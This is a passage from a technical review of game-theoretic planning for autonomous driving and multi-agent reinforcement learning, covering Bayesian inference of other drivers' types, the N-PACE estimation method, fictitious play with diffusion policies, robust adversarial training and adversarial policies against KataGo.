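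### From an acceleration to a belief

To learn from an action, an observer needs to know how likely each type is to take it. Zhang and colleagues assume that an action becomes exponentially less likely as its cost to the driver rises:

$$P(u_i \mid x, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(-H_i(x, u_i;\theta)\big)}{\sum_{u'}\exp\big(-H_i(x, u';\theta)\big)} .$$

This is a Boltzmann distribution, the same form as Sadigh's model of a driver. The program uses the network for the pair of types $\theta$ to calculate $H_i$, the Hamiltonian from the first section. The sum runs over the 16 whole-number accelerations from $-5$ to 10 metres per second squared.

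At this intersection the formula becomes simpler. The driver's acceleration affects $H_i$ only through the pedal cost $u_i^2$ and the term $u_i\,\partial V_i/\partial v_i$. Completing the square gives

$$P(u_i \mid x, \theta) \propto \exp\big(-(u_i - u_i^*)^2\big),$$

where $u_i^*$ is the best acceleration for those types. An acceleration that differs from $u_i^*$ by 1 is 0.37 times as likely as $u_i^*$ itself, and one that differs by 2 is 0.02 times as likely.

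Every 0.05 seconds, the observer applies Bayes' rule to the latest acceleration. It then moves the new belief $b$ slightly back towards the initial belief $b_0$:

$$b \leftarrow 0.95\,b + 0.05\,b_0 .$$

This reset lets a type recover after its probability mistakenly falls to zero, because a type that starts at 0.2 always has a probability of at least 0.01 before the next update. The reset also limits certainty by capping that type's probability at 0.96.

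Finally, the driver treats the other driver's most likely type as certain and follows the equilibrium policy for that type and the driver's own true type. The driver therefore acts the same whether the belief in that type is 0.51 or 0.96.

### What the other driver knows

The other driver's best acceleration depends on both drivers' types, so the observer has to decide which type the other driver attributes to it. A non-empathetic driver assumes that the other already knows its true type. An empathetic driver allows for the possibility that the other is wrong, and averages over what the other may believe. If $a$ stands for aggressive and $n$ for non-aggressive, an empathetic driver 1 calculates

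$$P(u_2 \mid x, \theta_2) = b(\theta_1{=}a)\,P(u_2 \mid x, \theta_2, a) + b(\theta_1{=}n)\,P(u_2 \mid x, \theta_2, n),$$

where $b(\theta_1)$ is driver 2's belief about driver 1.

Suppose both drivers are aggressive, but each thinks there is only a 0.2 probability that the other is. Car 2 is slightly ahead. The table gives made-up but plausible values for driver 2's best acceleration in metres per second squared.

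| Driver 2's type | Driver 1 is aggressive | Driver 1 is non-aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 2 | 0 |
| **Non-aggressive** | −1 | −1 |

An aggressive driver 2 has to speed up to cross first if it expects driver 1 to keep going, but only has to hold its speed if it expects driver 1 to hang back. A non-aggressive driver 2 slows down in either case.

Driver 2 wrongly expects caution, so it holds its speed and driver 1 observes an acceleration of 0. A non-empathetic driver 1 looks only at the first column, because it assumes that driver 2 knows it is aggressive. The observed value is 2 away from what an aggressive driver would do and 1 away from what a non-aggressive driver would do, so the relative likelihoods are 0.018 and 0.368. The probability that driver 2 is aggressive falls to

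$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.018}{0.2 \times 0.018 + 0.8 \times 0.368} = 0.012 .$$

An empathetic driver 1 uses both columns. The likelihood is then $0.2 \times 0.018 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.804$ for an aggressive driver 2 and still 0.368 for a non-aggressive one. Driver 1's probability that driver 2 is aggressive therefore rises to 0.353. The next table shows both beliefs over two updates, assuming driver 2 holds its speed and its belief about driver 1 stays at 0.2.

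| Probability that driver 2 is aggressive | Non-empathetic driver 1 | Empathetic driver 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| After the first update | 0.012 | 0.353 |
| After the reset | 0.022 | 0.346 |
| After the second update | 0.001 | 0.536 |
| After the reset | 0.011 | 0.519 |

After a tenth of a second, the empathetic driver thinks driver 2 is probably aggressive, so it can let driver 2 go first. The non-empathetic driver mistakes driver 2's lack of hurry for courtesy and is 99 per cent sure that driver 2 will give way. If driver 2 makes a similar mistake about driver 1, neither yields.

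If driver 2 later notices the danger and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, one update raises the non-empathetic belief from 0.011 to 0.99. The reset allows this recovery even after a long run of misleading evidence, though the recovery may come too late to brake.

However, the empathetic driver must also know that driver 2 started with a 0.2 probability that driver 1 was aggressive. Zhang and colleagues give both drivers the same initial beliefs and assume that each knows this, but strangers on a road do not. Both kinds of driver also become confident too quickly, because the update treats accelerations 0.05 seconds apart as independent evidence, although a driver holding its speed will probably continue to do so.

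### When empathy matters

*How Shall I Drive?* (Ren, Elliott et al., 2019) applies this reasoning to self-driving cars, building on earlier work on cooperative tasks. The paper describes a Waymo car that got stuck at an intersection because drivers on the other road never came to a complete stop. The car took this to mean that they wanted to go first, so it kept waiting. In the paper's method, the car considers every combination of what the other driver wants and what that driver thinks the car wants. It keeps the combinations that best predict the driver's last action and gives them equal weight.

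In *When Shall I Be Empathetic?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked in which encounters this extra reasoning makes a difference. They simulated two cars approaching an unmarked intersection at 18 metres per second from 15 to 20 metres along their roads. The two drivers always matched in whether they were aggressive and whether they were empathetic. Each initially gave an 80 per cent probability to one type for the other driver, which could be right or wrong. Each also inferred how erratic the other was by choosing between two versions of the Boltzmann model, one noisier than the other.

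Empathetic drivers had fewer collisions and a better combined result when the initial beliefs were wrong, but empathy made little difference when they were right. The researchers also checked at each step whether a driver was using the policy for the true pair of types. When the initial beliefs were wrong, non-empathetic drivers never used that policy, while empathetic drivers tended to find it when they were behind the other car. Chen and colleagues suggest that the leading car's acceleration is more informative, because a leader who doesn't hurry to get clear probably doesn't mind a small gap. The empathetic driver in the example above makes this inference.

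The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. The hypothesis was only that empathy helps from some starting positions, and the paper plots trajectories instead of reporting collision rates. The value networks were also inaccurate. When both drivers were aggressive and started level, the average relative error in the networks' slopes was about 84 per cent. Such errors distort both a driver's own acceleration and how it interprets the other driver's.

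Zhang and colleagues used better networks and counted collisions. Their 2022 conference paper tested only empathetic drivers, and their 2023 paper added non-empathetic ones. They compared the hybrid networks with the purely supervised ones. The table gives the collision rates.

| Both drivers are | Each expects the other to be | Hybrid, empathetic | Hybrid, non-empathetic | Supervised, empathetic | Supervised, non-empathetic |
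|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Non-aggressive | Non-aggressive | 0.67% | 0.67% | 6.67% | 6.67% |
| Non-aggressive | Aggressive | 2.00% | 2.67% | 2.67% | 2.67% |
| Aggressive | Non-aggressive | 2.00% | 2.67% | 8.00% | 4.00% |

As in the 2020 study, empathy made no difference when the drivers' initial beliefs were right. When those beliefs were wrong, empathetic drivers with hybrid networks collided slightly less often than non-empathetic ones. But when aggressive drivers expected the other driver to be cautious, where the worked example predicts that empathy helps most, empathetic drivers with supervised networks collided twice as often as non-empathetic ones.

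Whether these differences exceed sampling noise depends on how many encounters the researchers simulated. They say they used the same starting states as in their tests with known types, which would mean 600 encounters per cell. But the actual number may have been 150, because all 12 nonzero rates in the table are whole multiples of 1/150. With 600 encounters, only about one in four possible counts would give such a rate.

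The difference between 2.00 and 2.67 per cent is then either 12 collisions against 16 or 3 against 4, and chance could explain either. The difference between 8.00 and 4.00 per cent is either 48 collisions against 24, which would be hard to attribute to chance, or 12 against 6, which could well be chance. The table therefore gives no good evidence that empathy reduced collisions, and it may show that empathy increased them with the weaker networks.

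One possible reason is that an empathetic driver interprets the other's acceleration with the networks for all four pairs of types, while a non-empathetic driver uses only two. A bad slope in any of the four can distort the driver's belief. Better networks do seem to help. When non-aggressive drivers correctly expected caution, the supervised networks led to ten times as many collisions as the hybrid ones, which is unlikely to be chance even with only 150 encounters.

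Zhang and colleagues did not test mixed pairs, such as an aggressive driver meeting a cautious one or an empathetic driver meeting a non-empathetic one. A self-driving car would be in the second kind of pair whenever the human driver assumed that the car's intentions were obvious.

### Learning from someone who is also learning

With two types, a driver can list every possibility, but if aggressiveness can take any value in a range, the driver needs another way to track what the other driver believes. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2025; revised version at the AAMAS conference, 2026) introduced such a method, N-PACE. Each player maintains both $\hat\theta_2$, player 1's estimate of player 2's type, and $\hat\theta_1$, player 2's estimate of player 1's type.

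At each time step, player 1 does the following:

1. **Act.** Solve the game with its own true type $\theta_1$ and its estimate $\hat\theta_2$, using the iterative linear-quadratic method, and apply the first control.
2. **Predict.** Solve the game again with both estimates, $\hat\theta_1$ and $\hat\theta_2$. This gives the action that player 1 expects from player 2, and the action that player 2 presumably expects from player 1.
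3. **Learn.** Compare both predictions with the actual actions and adjust both estimates.

In the simplest version, each adjustment is a gradient step of size $\alpha$:

$$\hat\theta_2 \leftarrow \hat\theta_2 - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \pi_2}{\partial \hat\theta_2}\big(\pi_2(x;\hat\theta_2,\hat\theta_1) - u_2\big),$$

and likewise for $\hat\theta_1$. The experiments use a Bayesian variant that also tracks how uncertain each estimate is. If both players start with the same estimates and know each other's learning rules, they arrive at the same two numbers at every step without communicating.

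The usual alternative makes the non-empathetic assumption that the other player is an expert who knows player 1's type, so it uses the true $\theta_1$ in the prediction instead of $\hat\theta_1$.

A small example shows how this creates errors. Suppose that each player's action equals its own type plus $c$ times its estimate of the other's type. Player 2 then plays $\theta_2 + c\hat\theta_1$, but a player 1 who treats player 2 as an expert predicts $\hat\theta_2 + c\theta_1$. Let $e_i = \hat\theta_i - \theta_i$ be the error in each estimate. The gradient step gives

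$$e_2 \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,e_2 + \alpha c\,e_1 \quad\text{(expert assumption)}, \qquad e_2 \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,e_2 \quad\text{(N-PACE)}.$$

Under the expert assumption, each player's error adds to the other's. If both errors start at 1, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $c = 1.5$, they grow by 10 per cent per step and reach 2.6 after ten steps, while under N-PACE they shrink to 0.11. A smaller step size only slows the growth. If $c = 0.5$, the errors shrink under both assumptions, but after ten steps they are still 0.35 under the expert assumption.

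Soltanian and Zhang prove more generally that if each player's policy is linear in its own type and the data vary enough, the N-PACE estimates converge for small enough steps, up to an error caused by measurement noise. Estimates that rely on the expert assumption can fail at every step size. Policies are typically linear in the type when the type is a destination, but not in the paper's driving examples, where aggressiveness scales a curved collision penalty. The evidence for N-PACE in those examples therefore comes from simulation.

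In one simulation that fits the theorem better, two players land a spacecraft together. One controls its rotation and knows only the target's horizontal position, and the other controls its thrust and knows only the vertical position. With N-PACE, the craft landed close to the target. When each player treated the other as an expert, the estimates overshot and the craft landed elsewhere.

The main driving test had two cars at an intersection. The researchers drew 300 pairs of aggressiveness values at random and ran every method on them. They also tried a worst-case planner, which assumed the other driver had whichever type in the range was worst for the planner.

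| Method | Collisions in 300 runs | Average control effort (m/s²) | Average time to cross (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types known | 0 | 5.00 | 1.497 |
| Other driver treated as an expert | 13 | 4.92 | 1.593 |
| N-PACE | 4 | 4.86 | 1.599 |
| N-PACE with signalling, $\eta = 0.1$ | 1 | 5.42 | 1.521 |
| N-PACE with signalling, $\eta = 1$ | 0 | 5.44 | 1.499 |
| N-PACE with signalling, $\eta = 10$ | 0 | 5.45 | 1.489 |
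| Worst case over types | 2 | 6.23 | 1.651 |

The difference between 13 and 4 collisions is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2025 version reported 12 and 4. The differences among N-PACE, its signalling versions and the worst-case planner are too small to rank them on safety. The worst-case planner was the slowest and used the most effort, yet it had two collisions. It planned for the worst case over the other driver's type, not over everything the other car might do, and it penalized near-collisions rather than ruling them out.

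The signalling versions add a term to each player's cost:

$$\eta\,\big(\hat\theta_1^{\text{next}} - \theta_1\big)^2 .$$

Player 1 now prefers actions that will bring player 2's next estimate closer to the truth. With $\eta = 1$, the cars used 12 per cent more effort than with plain N-PACE but crossed almost as quickly as cars whose drivers knew each other's types. Soltanian and Zhang prove that a larger $\eta$ never makes the next estimate worse if everything else at that step stays the same. The method assumes that each driver wants the other to understand them, which is false for a driver who benefits from being misread.

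N-PACE also requires each player to know how the other learns and what its initial estimates were. A company that programs a whole fleet has this information, but a self-driving car that meets a human driver does not. To test the effect of errors in this knowledge, Soltanian and Zhang simulated a merge in which each driver's guess about the other's initial estimate was wrong by up to 70 per cent. The estimates converged to the true types in all 50 runs, but began to diverge when the errors were larger. In another 50 runs, they converged even though each driver misjudged the other's initial uncertainty, and hence its speed of learning, by up to 55 per cent. These margins are useful, but both drivers still used the same kind of learning rule. The researchers suggest learning a person's rule from data, but leave this to future work.

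### The equilibrium that researchers cannot yet compute

Zhang and colleagues could compare their networks with solved equilibria when types were known, but had no such benchmark when types were private. They point out that nobody has proved in general that a general-sum differential game with private types and state constraints has an equilibrium value, or described what that value would look like. A collision rate can show that one planner does better than another, but not how far either is from the best possible play.

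The natural candidate for a solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of policies and beliefs in which every policy is a best response given the beliefs, and every belief follows from the policies by Bayes' rule. The policies and beliefs therefore depend on each other. In the worked example, holding speed suggests aggressiveness because a cautious driver would ease off. But a cautious driver who knows this has a reason to hold speed too, which would make holding speed weaker evidence of aggressiveness. Chen and colleagues noted in 2020 that no general algorithm could compute such equilibria, and that researchers had demonstrated the most promising method only on games with two players and two steps.

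The planners in this section avoid the circular dependence by calculating values as if everyone knew the types and updating the beliefs separately. They choose each action without considering how it will change later beliefs. N-PACE with signalling is a partial exception because it accounts for the action's effect on the next belief update.

A player's value in a general-sum game can be discontinuous even when no types are private. *Universal Nash Equilibrium Strategies for Differential Games* (2013) gives a simple example. Player 1 moves a point along a line at a speed of at most 1 for one unit of time and wants it to finish as far from zero as possible. Player 2 has no control and wants the point to finish as far to the right as possible. If the point starts just right of zero, player 1 moves it right and player 2 gets about 1, but if it starts just left of zero, player 1 moves it left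 and player 2 gets about $-1$. Player 2's value therefore jumps at zero, even though the game has no collisions or state constraints.

The number of solutions can also vary. For two-player games on a line with no end date, Bressan reports that the Hamilton-Jacobi equations have exactly one admissible solution if both players' running costs rise in the same direction. If one cost rises exactly as fast as the other falls, there can be infinitely many. Anyone developing a theory of private types would have to specify which solution each player expects for every combination of types.

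Recent work has made progress mainly on zero-sum games, where the players do not have to agree on one of several values. According to *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026), Cardaliaguet proved that zero-sum differential games with asymmetric information have a value. The paper adds a faster solver for the linear-quadratic case in which only one player has private information. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026) addresses the circularity directly by computing beliefs and equilibrium strategies together, but again for two-player zero-sum games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Even in that setting, *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) leaves to future work the conditions under which its equilibria exist and the case of several players with private types.

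*Linear-Quadratic Non-zero Sum Differential Game with Asymmetric Delayed Information* (2025) finds a Nash equilibrium for a general-sum game, but its players differ in how late their information arrives rather than in what they want. None of these results covers two drivers with private types, partly shared interests and a collision to avoid.

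## Racing and tag against opponents not seen in training

In the intersection tests, both drivers used the same kind of network or learning rule, so neither faced an unfamiliar kind of opponent. *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) trains players for simulated racing and tag, then tests them against players trained with other methods. Each player learns by reinforcement learning, using trial and error to maximise its return, the total reward it collects during a game.

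### Practising against every past opponent

The simplest way to train a game-playing program is self-play, in which the program plays against its own latest version. Training this way can cycle through the same policies, with each new policy beating the last but being no harder to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who meets only rock learns to play paper, an opponent who meets only paper learns to play scissors, and a player who meets only scissors learns to play rock again.

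Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, has each player prepare for a mixture of everything the opponent has played. Let $\bar\pi_i^k$ be player $i$'s average policy after $k$ rounds. In the next round, player $i$ trains a best response $B_i$ to the other player's average and adds it to its own:

$$\bar\pi_i^{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}\,\bar\pi_i^k + \frac{1}{k+1}\,B_i\big(\bar\pi_j^k\big).$$

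After ten rounds, the average contains ten best responses, and DiffFP plays it by picking one of them at random with equal probability. In rock-paper-scissors, the averages approach playing each move one third of the time, a strategy no opponent can beat in the long run. Fictitious play converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many moves. DiffFP relies on an extension that allows approximate best responses, as long as the approximations keep improving.

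In general-sum games, fictitious play may not converge, and when it does, the result can be poor. Suppose the two drivers at the crossing in the first section learn this way from the same starting point. Each prefers to go only while the other goes less than 4.9 per cent of the time, so both end up going at that average frequency. Both then wait in 90 per cent of encounters, and each driver's average loss is 4.9 seconds, barely less than the 5 seconds if both always waited.

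Karthikeyan and Pant present their theory for zero-sum games but describe racing as general-sum, because a collision is bad for both cars. They argue that learning can still converge only to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a Nash equilibrium. A point can satisfy those conditions without being an equilibrium, and the argument does not show that learning will reach one.

### Keeping several good moves

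A racing car can often overtake on either side. Most learned policies choose actions from a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak. If passing one metre to the left and one metre to the right are equally good, a Gaussian fitted to both is centred on the car ahead, and 38 per cent of the actions drawn from it fall within half a metre of that car. In practice, such a policy usually settles on one side, and the opponent can learn to block that side.

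A diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, can keep both options. During training, a program takes a good action $a_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$a_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,a_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

As $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, until only noise remains. A network learns to predict the noise from $a_t$, $t$ and what the player observes. To choose an action, the policy starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. Depending on the starting noise, the action ends up on the left or the right, but rarely in between.

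A second network, the critic, estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The program shifts recorded actions in the direction that raises $Q$ and stores the improved versions, and the diffusion model learns to imitate them.

### Measuring how far a policy is from equilibrium

Exploitability is the total that players could gain by switching to best responses. With $R_i$ for player $i$'s expected return, it is

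$$E = \sum_i \Big[R_i\big(B_i(\pi_j), \pi_j\big) - R_i(\pi_i, \pi_j)\Big].$$

If two players always play rock, and a win is worth 1 point and a loss $-1$, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so $E$, the sum of these gains, is 2. At a Nash equilibrium, $E = 0$. In racing and tag, a program also has to learn the best responses. If it learns them badly, it misses ways to beat the policy, and the estimate of $E$ is too low.

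In the racing tests, Karthikeyan and Pant ran the same fictitious-play loop with two standard learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3. Measured exploitability seemed to converge for both, yet the TD3 cars drove in loops without getting round the track and the SAC cars often left it. The measurements probably didn't reflect these failures because neither algorithm found a response good enough to expose them.

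Learning curves that level off cannot replace this measure either. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study of drones that chase and evade each other, the two sides adapted to each other over several rounds before their returns settled. The paper presents this as a sign of a nearby Nash equilibrium, but the returns could also have settled because both learners had stopped finding improvements.

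### Results in racing and tag

The method that came closest to DiffFP in racing was Q-score matching (QSM), which also generates actions from noise. A DiffFP car that started behind the leader caught up or overtook in 12 of 20 trials and crashed once, while a QSM car did so in 3 and crashed 4 times. In races with three to five unfamiliar cars, DiffFP crashed in 4 of 20 and QSM in 11. That difference is barely statistically significant, and DiffFP's crash rate of one race in five is still high.

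In the tag game, three pursuers try to catch one evader. The table gives the percentage of games that the evader won.

| Evader | DiffFP pursuers | SAC pursuers | TD3 pursuers | QSM pursuers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffFP | Not reported | 81 | 89 | 64 |
| SAC | 75 | Not reported | Not reported | 42 |
| TD3 | 66 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| QSM | 68 | 66 | Not reported | Not reported |

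As the evader, DiffFP beat SAC's pursuers 81 to 19, but the game favours evaders, and the SAC evader beat DiffFP's pursuers 75 to 25. DiffFP was therefore only six points better than SAC in each role, a difference that chance could easily explain if each figure comes from 100 games. DiffFP led TD3 by a clear 23 points but trailed QSM by four. QSM's pursuers also caught the SAC evader far more often than DiffFP's did (58 per cent against 25).

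Karthikeyan and Pant suggest that tag helps the older algorithms because training against three pursuers resembles training against a varied population. In a second game, where a team hides its true destination from an adversary, DiffFP outperformed SAC in both roles. But when the researchers trained the SAC adversary with a larger population, its result against DiffFP improved by 90 per cent. An unfamiliar opponent can therefore be a weak test if it is poorly trained.

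One side may also learn faster than the other. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026), the pursuer improved much faster than the evader and won consistently after several hundred rounds. A procedure called role sampling kept the two sides more evenly matched.

### An adversary whose only goal is failure

A designer can also train one adversary to make the learner fail, instead of collecting past opponents. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, did this with simulated robots that walked, hopped or swam. The adversary pushed each robot at chosen points, such as its feet, and received the robot's reward with the sign reversed. Training alternated between the two policies, improving one while the other stayed fixed. The pushes stood in for errors in the simulator, such as the wrong friction or mass.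 Over 50 training runs per task, training with the adversary raised the average return in all four of the harder tasks, even when nothing pushed the robots during testing.

This method tries to learn a security policy against a chosen set of pushes, so the result depends on how strong the pushes are. Pinto and colleagues warn that large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from succeeding. If every action ends in the same failure, the learner can't tell which action is better. If it can avoid a crash only by not trying, it becomes overly cautious. For example, a car that crashes whenever it tries to merge learns to stay on the ramp, even when a courteous driver leaves a gap. Each side's task also changes whenever the other learns, and simple gradient learning can cycle indefinitely, as it did in some linear games.

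Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, restrained the adversary by rewarding it for keeping the task solvable. It maximises

$$-\alpha R + (1-\alpha)V^*,$$

where $R$ is the learner's return and $V^*$ is the best return that any policy could get in the conditions the adversary creates. The program estimates $V^*$ by training a second learner in those conditions. The table uses made-up returns for a merging car to show how $\alpha$ changes the adversary's choice.

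| Traffic | Learner's return | Best possible return | Score, α = 1 | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 | **10** |
| Narrow gap | 2 | 9 | −2 | **3.5** | 9 |
| Blocked lane | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the adversary blocks the lane. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it maximises the gap between what the learner achieves and what the learner could have achieved, so it chooses traffic that the learner can still learn to handle. As the learner improves, the adversary has to choose harder traffic.

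Huang and colleagues also treat the learner as a Stackelberg leader, since a designer has to commit to a policy before deploying it. Each learning step accounts for how the adversary's best response will change, with the same kind of formula as Sadigh's lane-changing planner. With $\alpha = 0.5$ throughout, this made training steadier than two methods that ignored the adversary's reaction. It needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large networks.

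In a simulated highway merge, an unrestrained adversary learned within about 20 rounds to block the main lane before the learner arrived. The learner then always drove to the end of the ramp and hit it. Against the restrained adversary, the learner learned to enter the middle lane and move straight on to the far one. It also did much better than the other policies when tested against cars with a range of aggressiveness.

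The right value of $\alpha$ may be hard to guess. In a second task, landing a spacecraft whose engines respond late, 0.4 and 0.5 worked well, but 0.6 made the policy too cautious. A version that adjusted $\alpha$ automatically did about as well as the best fixed value.

### The worst response that still makes sense

Even a solvable task can be unrealistic. A strategic opponent is unlikely to choose the response that hurts the ego player most, which is also Starr and Ho's objection to security policies. The designer should therefore look for the worst response that still serves the opponent's own goal.

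Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, study a leader who faces this problem. For a single opponent it becomes

$$\max_{\pi_1}\ \min_{\pi_2 \in X_\varepsilon(\pi_1)} R_1(\pi_1, \pi_2),$$

where $X_\varepsilon(\pi_1)$ contains every response that the opponent could improve on by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the opponent must play a best response, as in a Stackelberg game. With a large enough $\varepsilon$ it may do anything, and the solution is a security policy.

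At the crossing in the first section, if player 1 goes, player 2 loses 97 seconds by going too. A player 2 who gives up at most $\varepsilon$ seconds on average can therefore go with probability up to $\varepsilon/97$, and player 1 then loses up to about $1.03\varepsilon$ seconds on average. If player 1 waits, player 2's best response is to go, and player 1 loses at most $3 + 0.4\varepsilon$ seconds for $\varepsilon$ up to 5. For $\varepsilon = 1$, player 1 loses at most 1.03 seconds by going and 3.4 by waiting, so going is better. Waiting becomes better once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 4.8, so the choice depends on how irrational the other driver might be.

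With several opponents, the calculation is much harder because they also respond to one another. Zhao and colleagues describe their joint behaviour as a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint plan in which no player expects to gain by ignoring the plan and always taking one fixed action. A shared signal, such as a traffic light, may coordinate the plan. There may be infinitely many such plans, and finding the worst one for the leader is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every game. Even finding a plan that is any worse for the leader than the best one is NP-hard. A designer who simulates rational opponents may therefore see only behaviour that does not harm the leader.

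Zhao and colleagues found a way round this for smooth games. Let $c_i$ be player $i$'s cost and $C$ the total cost. A game is smooth if, for any two joint plans $x$ and $x^*$,

$$\sum_i c_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}) \le \lambda\,C(x^*) + \mu\,C(x).$$

The left side adds up the cost each player would have if it alone switched from $x$ to its part of $x^*$. The condition limits the total cost of selfish play to at most $\rho = \lambda/(1-\mu)$ times that of the best coordinated plan.

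In their method, each simulated opponent's payoff mixes its own reward with the harm it does to the leader. The opponents learn by no-regret dynamics, each adjusting its play until, on average, no single fixed action would have done better in hindsight. The program changes the mixture to limit how much of its own reward an opponent sacrifices. In smooth games, the method runs in manageable time and finds at least $1/\rho$ of the greatest possible harm, apart from a small error. For traffic networks where delay rises in proportion to the number of users, $\rho$ is 2.5, so the method finds at least 40 per cent of that harm.

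The practical version replaces the no-regret procedure with ordinary reinforcement learning and loses the guarantee. In a randomly generated four-player game, a leader with standard training scored 104 against the expected opponents and $-232$ against strongly hostile ones, while a robust leader scored 221 and $-53$. In a simulated economy where taxpayers were more averse to risk than expected, a robust tax policy scored 164 and a policy with standard training scored 123. An older tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez scored 189, higher than both learned policies.

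These games have finitely many actions, but racing cars have continuous controls, so applying the 40 per cent figure to racing requires first proving a similar smoothness condition.

Adversaries cause a related problem in cooperative games, where a partner that wants a low joint score can refuse to play. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a training method that prevents this self-sabotage but still finds weaknesses in already trained policies. In a cooking game, the method produced partners that worked badly with others but did not reduce the joint score to zero.

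### Losing to an opponent trained for the purpose

A policy can beat every ordinary opponent and still have a weakness that an opponent trained specifically against it can find. The best-known evidence comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and trained an adversary only on games against it. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. It won more than 97 per cent of games against a superhuman version of KataGo, and its training took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

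The adversary beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. Since wins can form a cycle like this, as in rock-paper-scissors, a high average win rate is weak evidence that a policy is hard to exploit. A successful adversary establishes a lower bound on a policy's exploitability, but the policy may still be unsafe if an adversary fails to beat it.

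Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was one that KataGo's developers had already adopted, adding examples of the attack to its training. KataGo then never lost to the original adversary, but after further training that adversary won 92 per cent of games. The second defence, a different type of network, was also vulnerable. The third alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender, won 81 per cent of games against it. That attacker did worse when the defender searched further ahead, so the defence had some effect.

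Go should be a favourable case for defence because it is zero-sum and every legal move is known. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported similar results in the fighting game Street Fighter. It measured exploitability by freezing each policy and training an opponent against it. Policies trained against a population of opponents were usually harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but none of the competitive training methods reliably produced a policy that resisted exploitation.

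*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier attacks on simulated wrestling robots that needed less than 3 per cent of the training steps used for the robots themselves. Retraining a robot against one attacker can also make it weaker against others. The paper's defence has the attacker learn much faster than the defender, so that the attacker is always close to its best response. The defender then improves its worst case instead of adapting to an outdated attacker.

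*Learning Robust Policies Against Adversarial and Strategic Opponents in General-Sum Differential Games* proves that, for games with finitely many states and actions, the defender's average exploitability approaches the lowest possible value. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in simulated robot wrestling the method still gave attackers less success than self-play, fictitious play or training at equal speeds.

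Liu and colleagues also let the attacker choose the opponent's action with only probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and otherwise the opponent behaves normally. This keeps the opponent closer to familiar behaviour, but the attacker's only objective is still to cause failure, even if the opponent's own goal partly overlaps with the defender's.

A player could instead keep several specialised policies and switch between them. In *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026), pursuers choose among best responses to evaders that reason one, two or more steps ahead. Identifying the evader's level of reasoning may not be enough, because each best response was trained from the start of a chase and may perform badly from a position that another policy created. The paper tests this by revealing the evader's true level partway through a chase.

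### Races between real machines

Full-size driverless cars race each other in the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that a team from the Technical University of Munich used to win the first competition. The team raced only against that year's entrants, so the win doesn't show how the software would do against a car built to exploit it.

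Drone races give more direct evidence about unfamiliar opponents. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drones against each other in simulation. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate while ahead, 5 for passing one while behind and 50 for finishing a lap first, so the game was general-sum. The drones learned to overtake and block without any specific reward for doing so. In simulation, the chosen policy won 91 per cent of its races against three policies trained in other ways.

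The researchers then raced the same policies on real 32-gram drones, three times per pairing. One rival had transferred poorly to real drones and lost to all its other opponents. The otherwise successful policy crashed in all three races against this rival, twice while clearly ahead, and each race ended in a draw. The rival flew erratically, in ways that had not come up in the policy's training, but this was not a tactic to cause a crash.

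In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a drone-racing policy against a wider range of opponents. Three-quarters of the time, the learner raced past versions of itself, with recent versions more likely to be chosen. Its other opponents came from a fixed league of 20 policies, including reckless ones that had learned to fly alone and ignored other drones.

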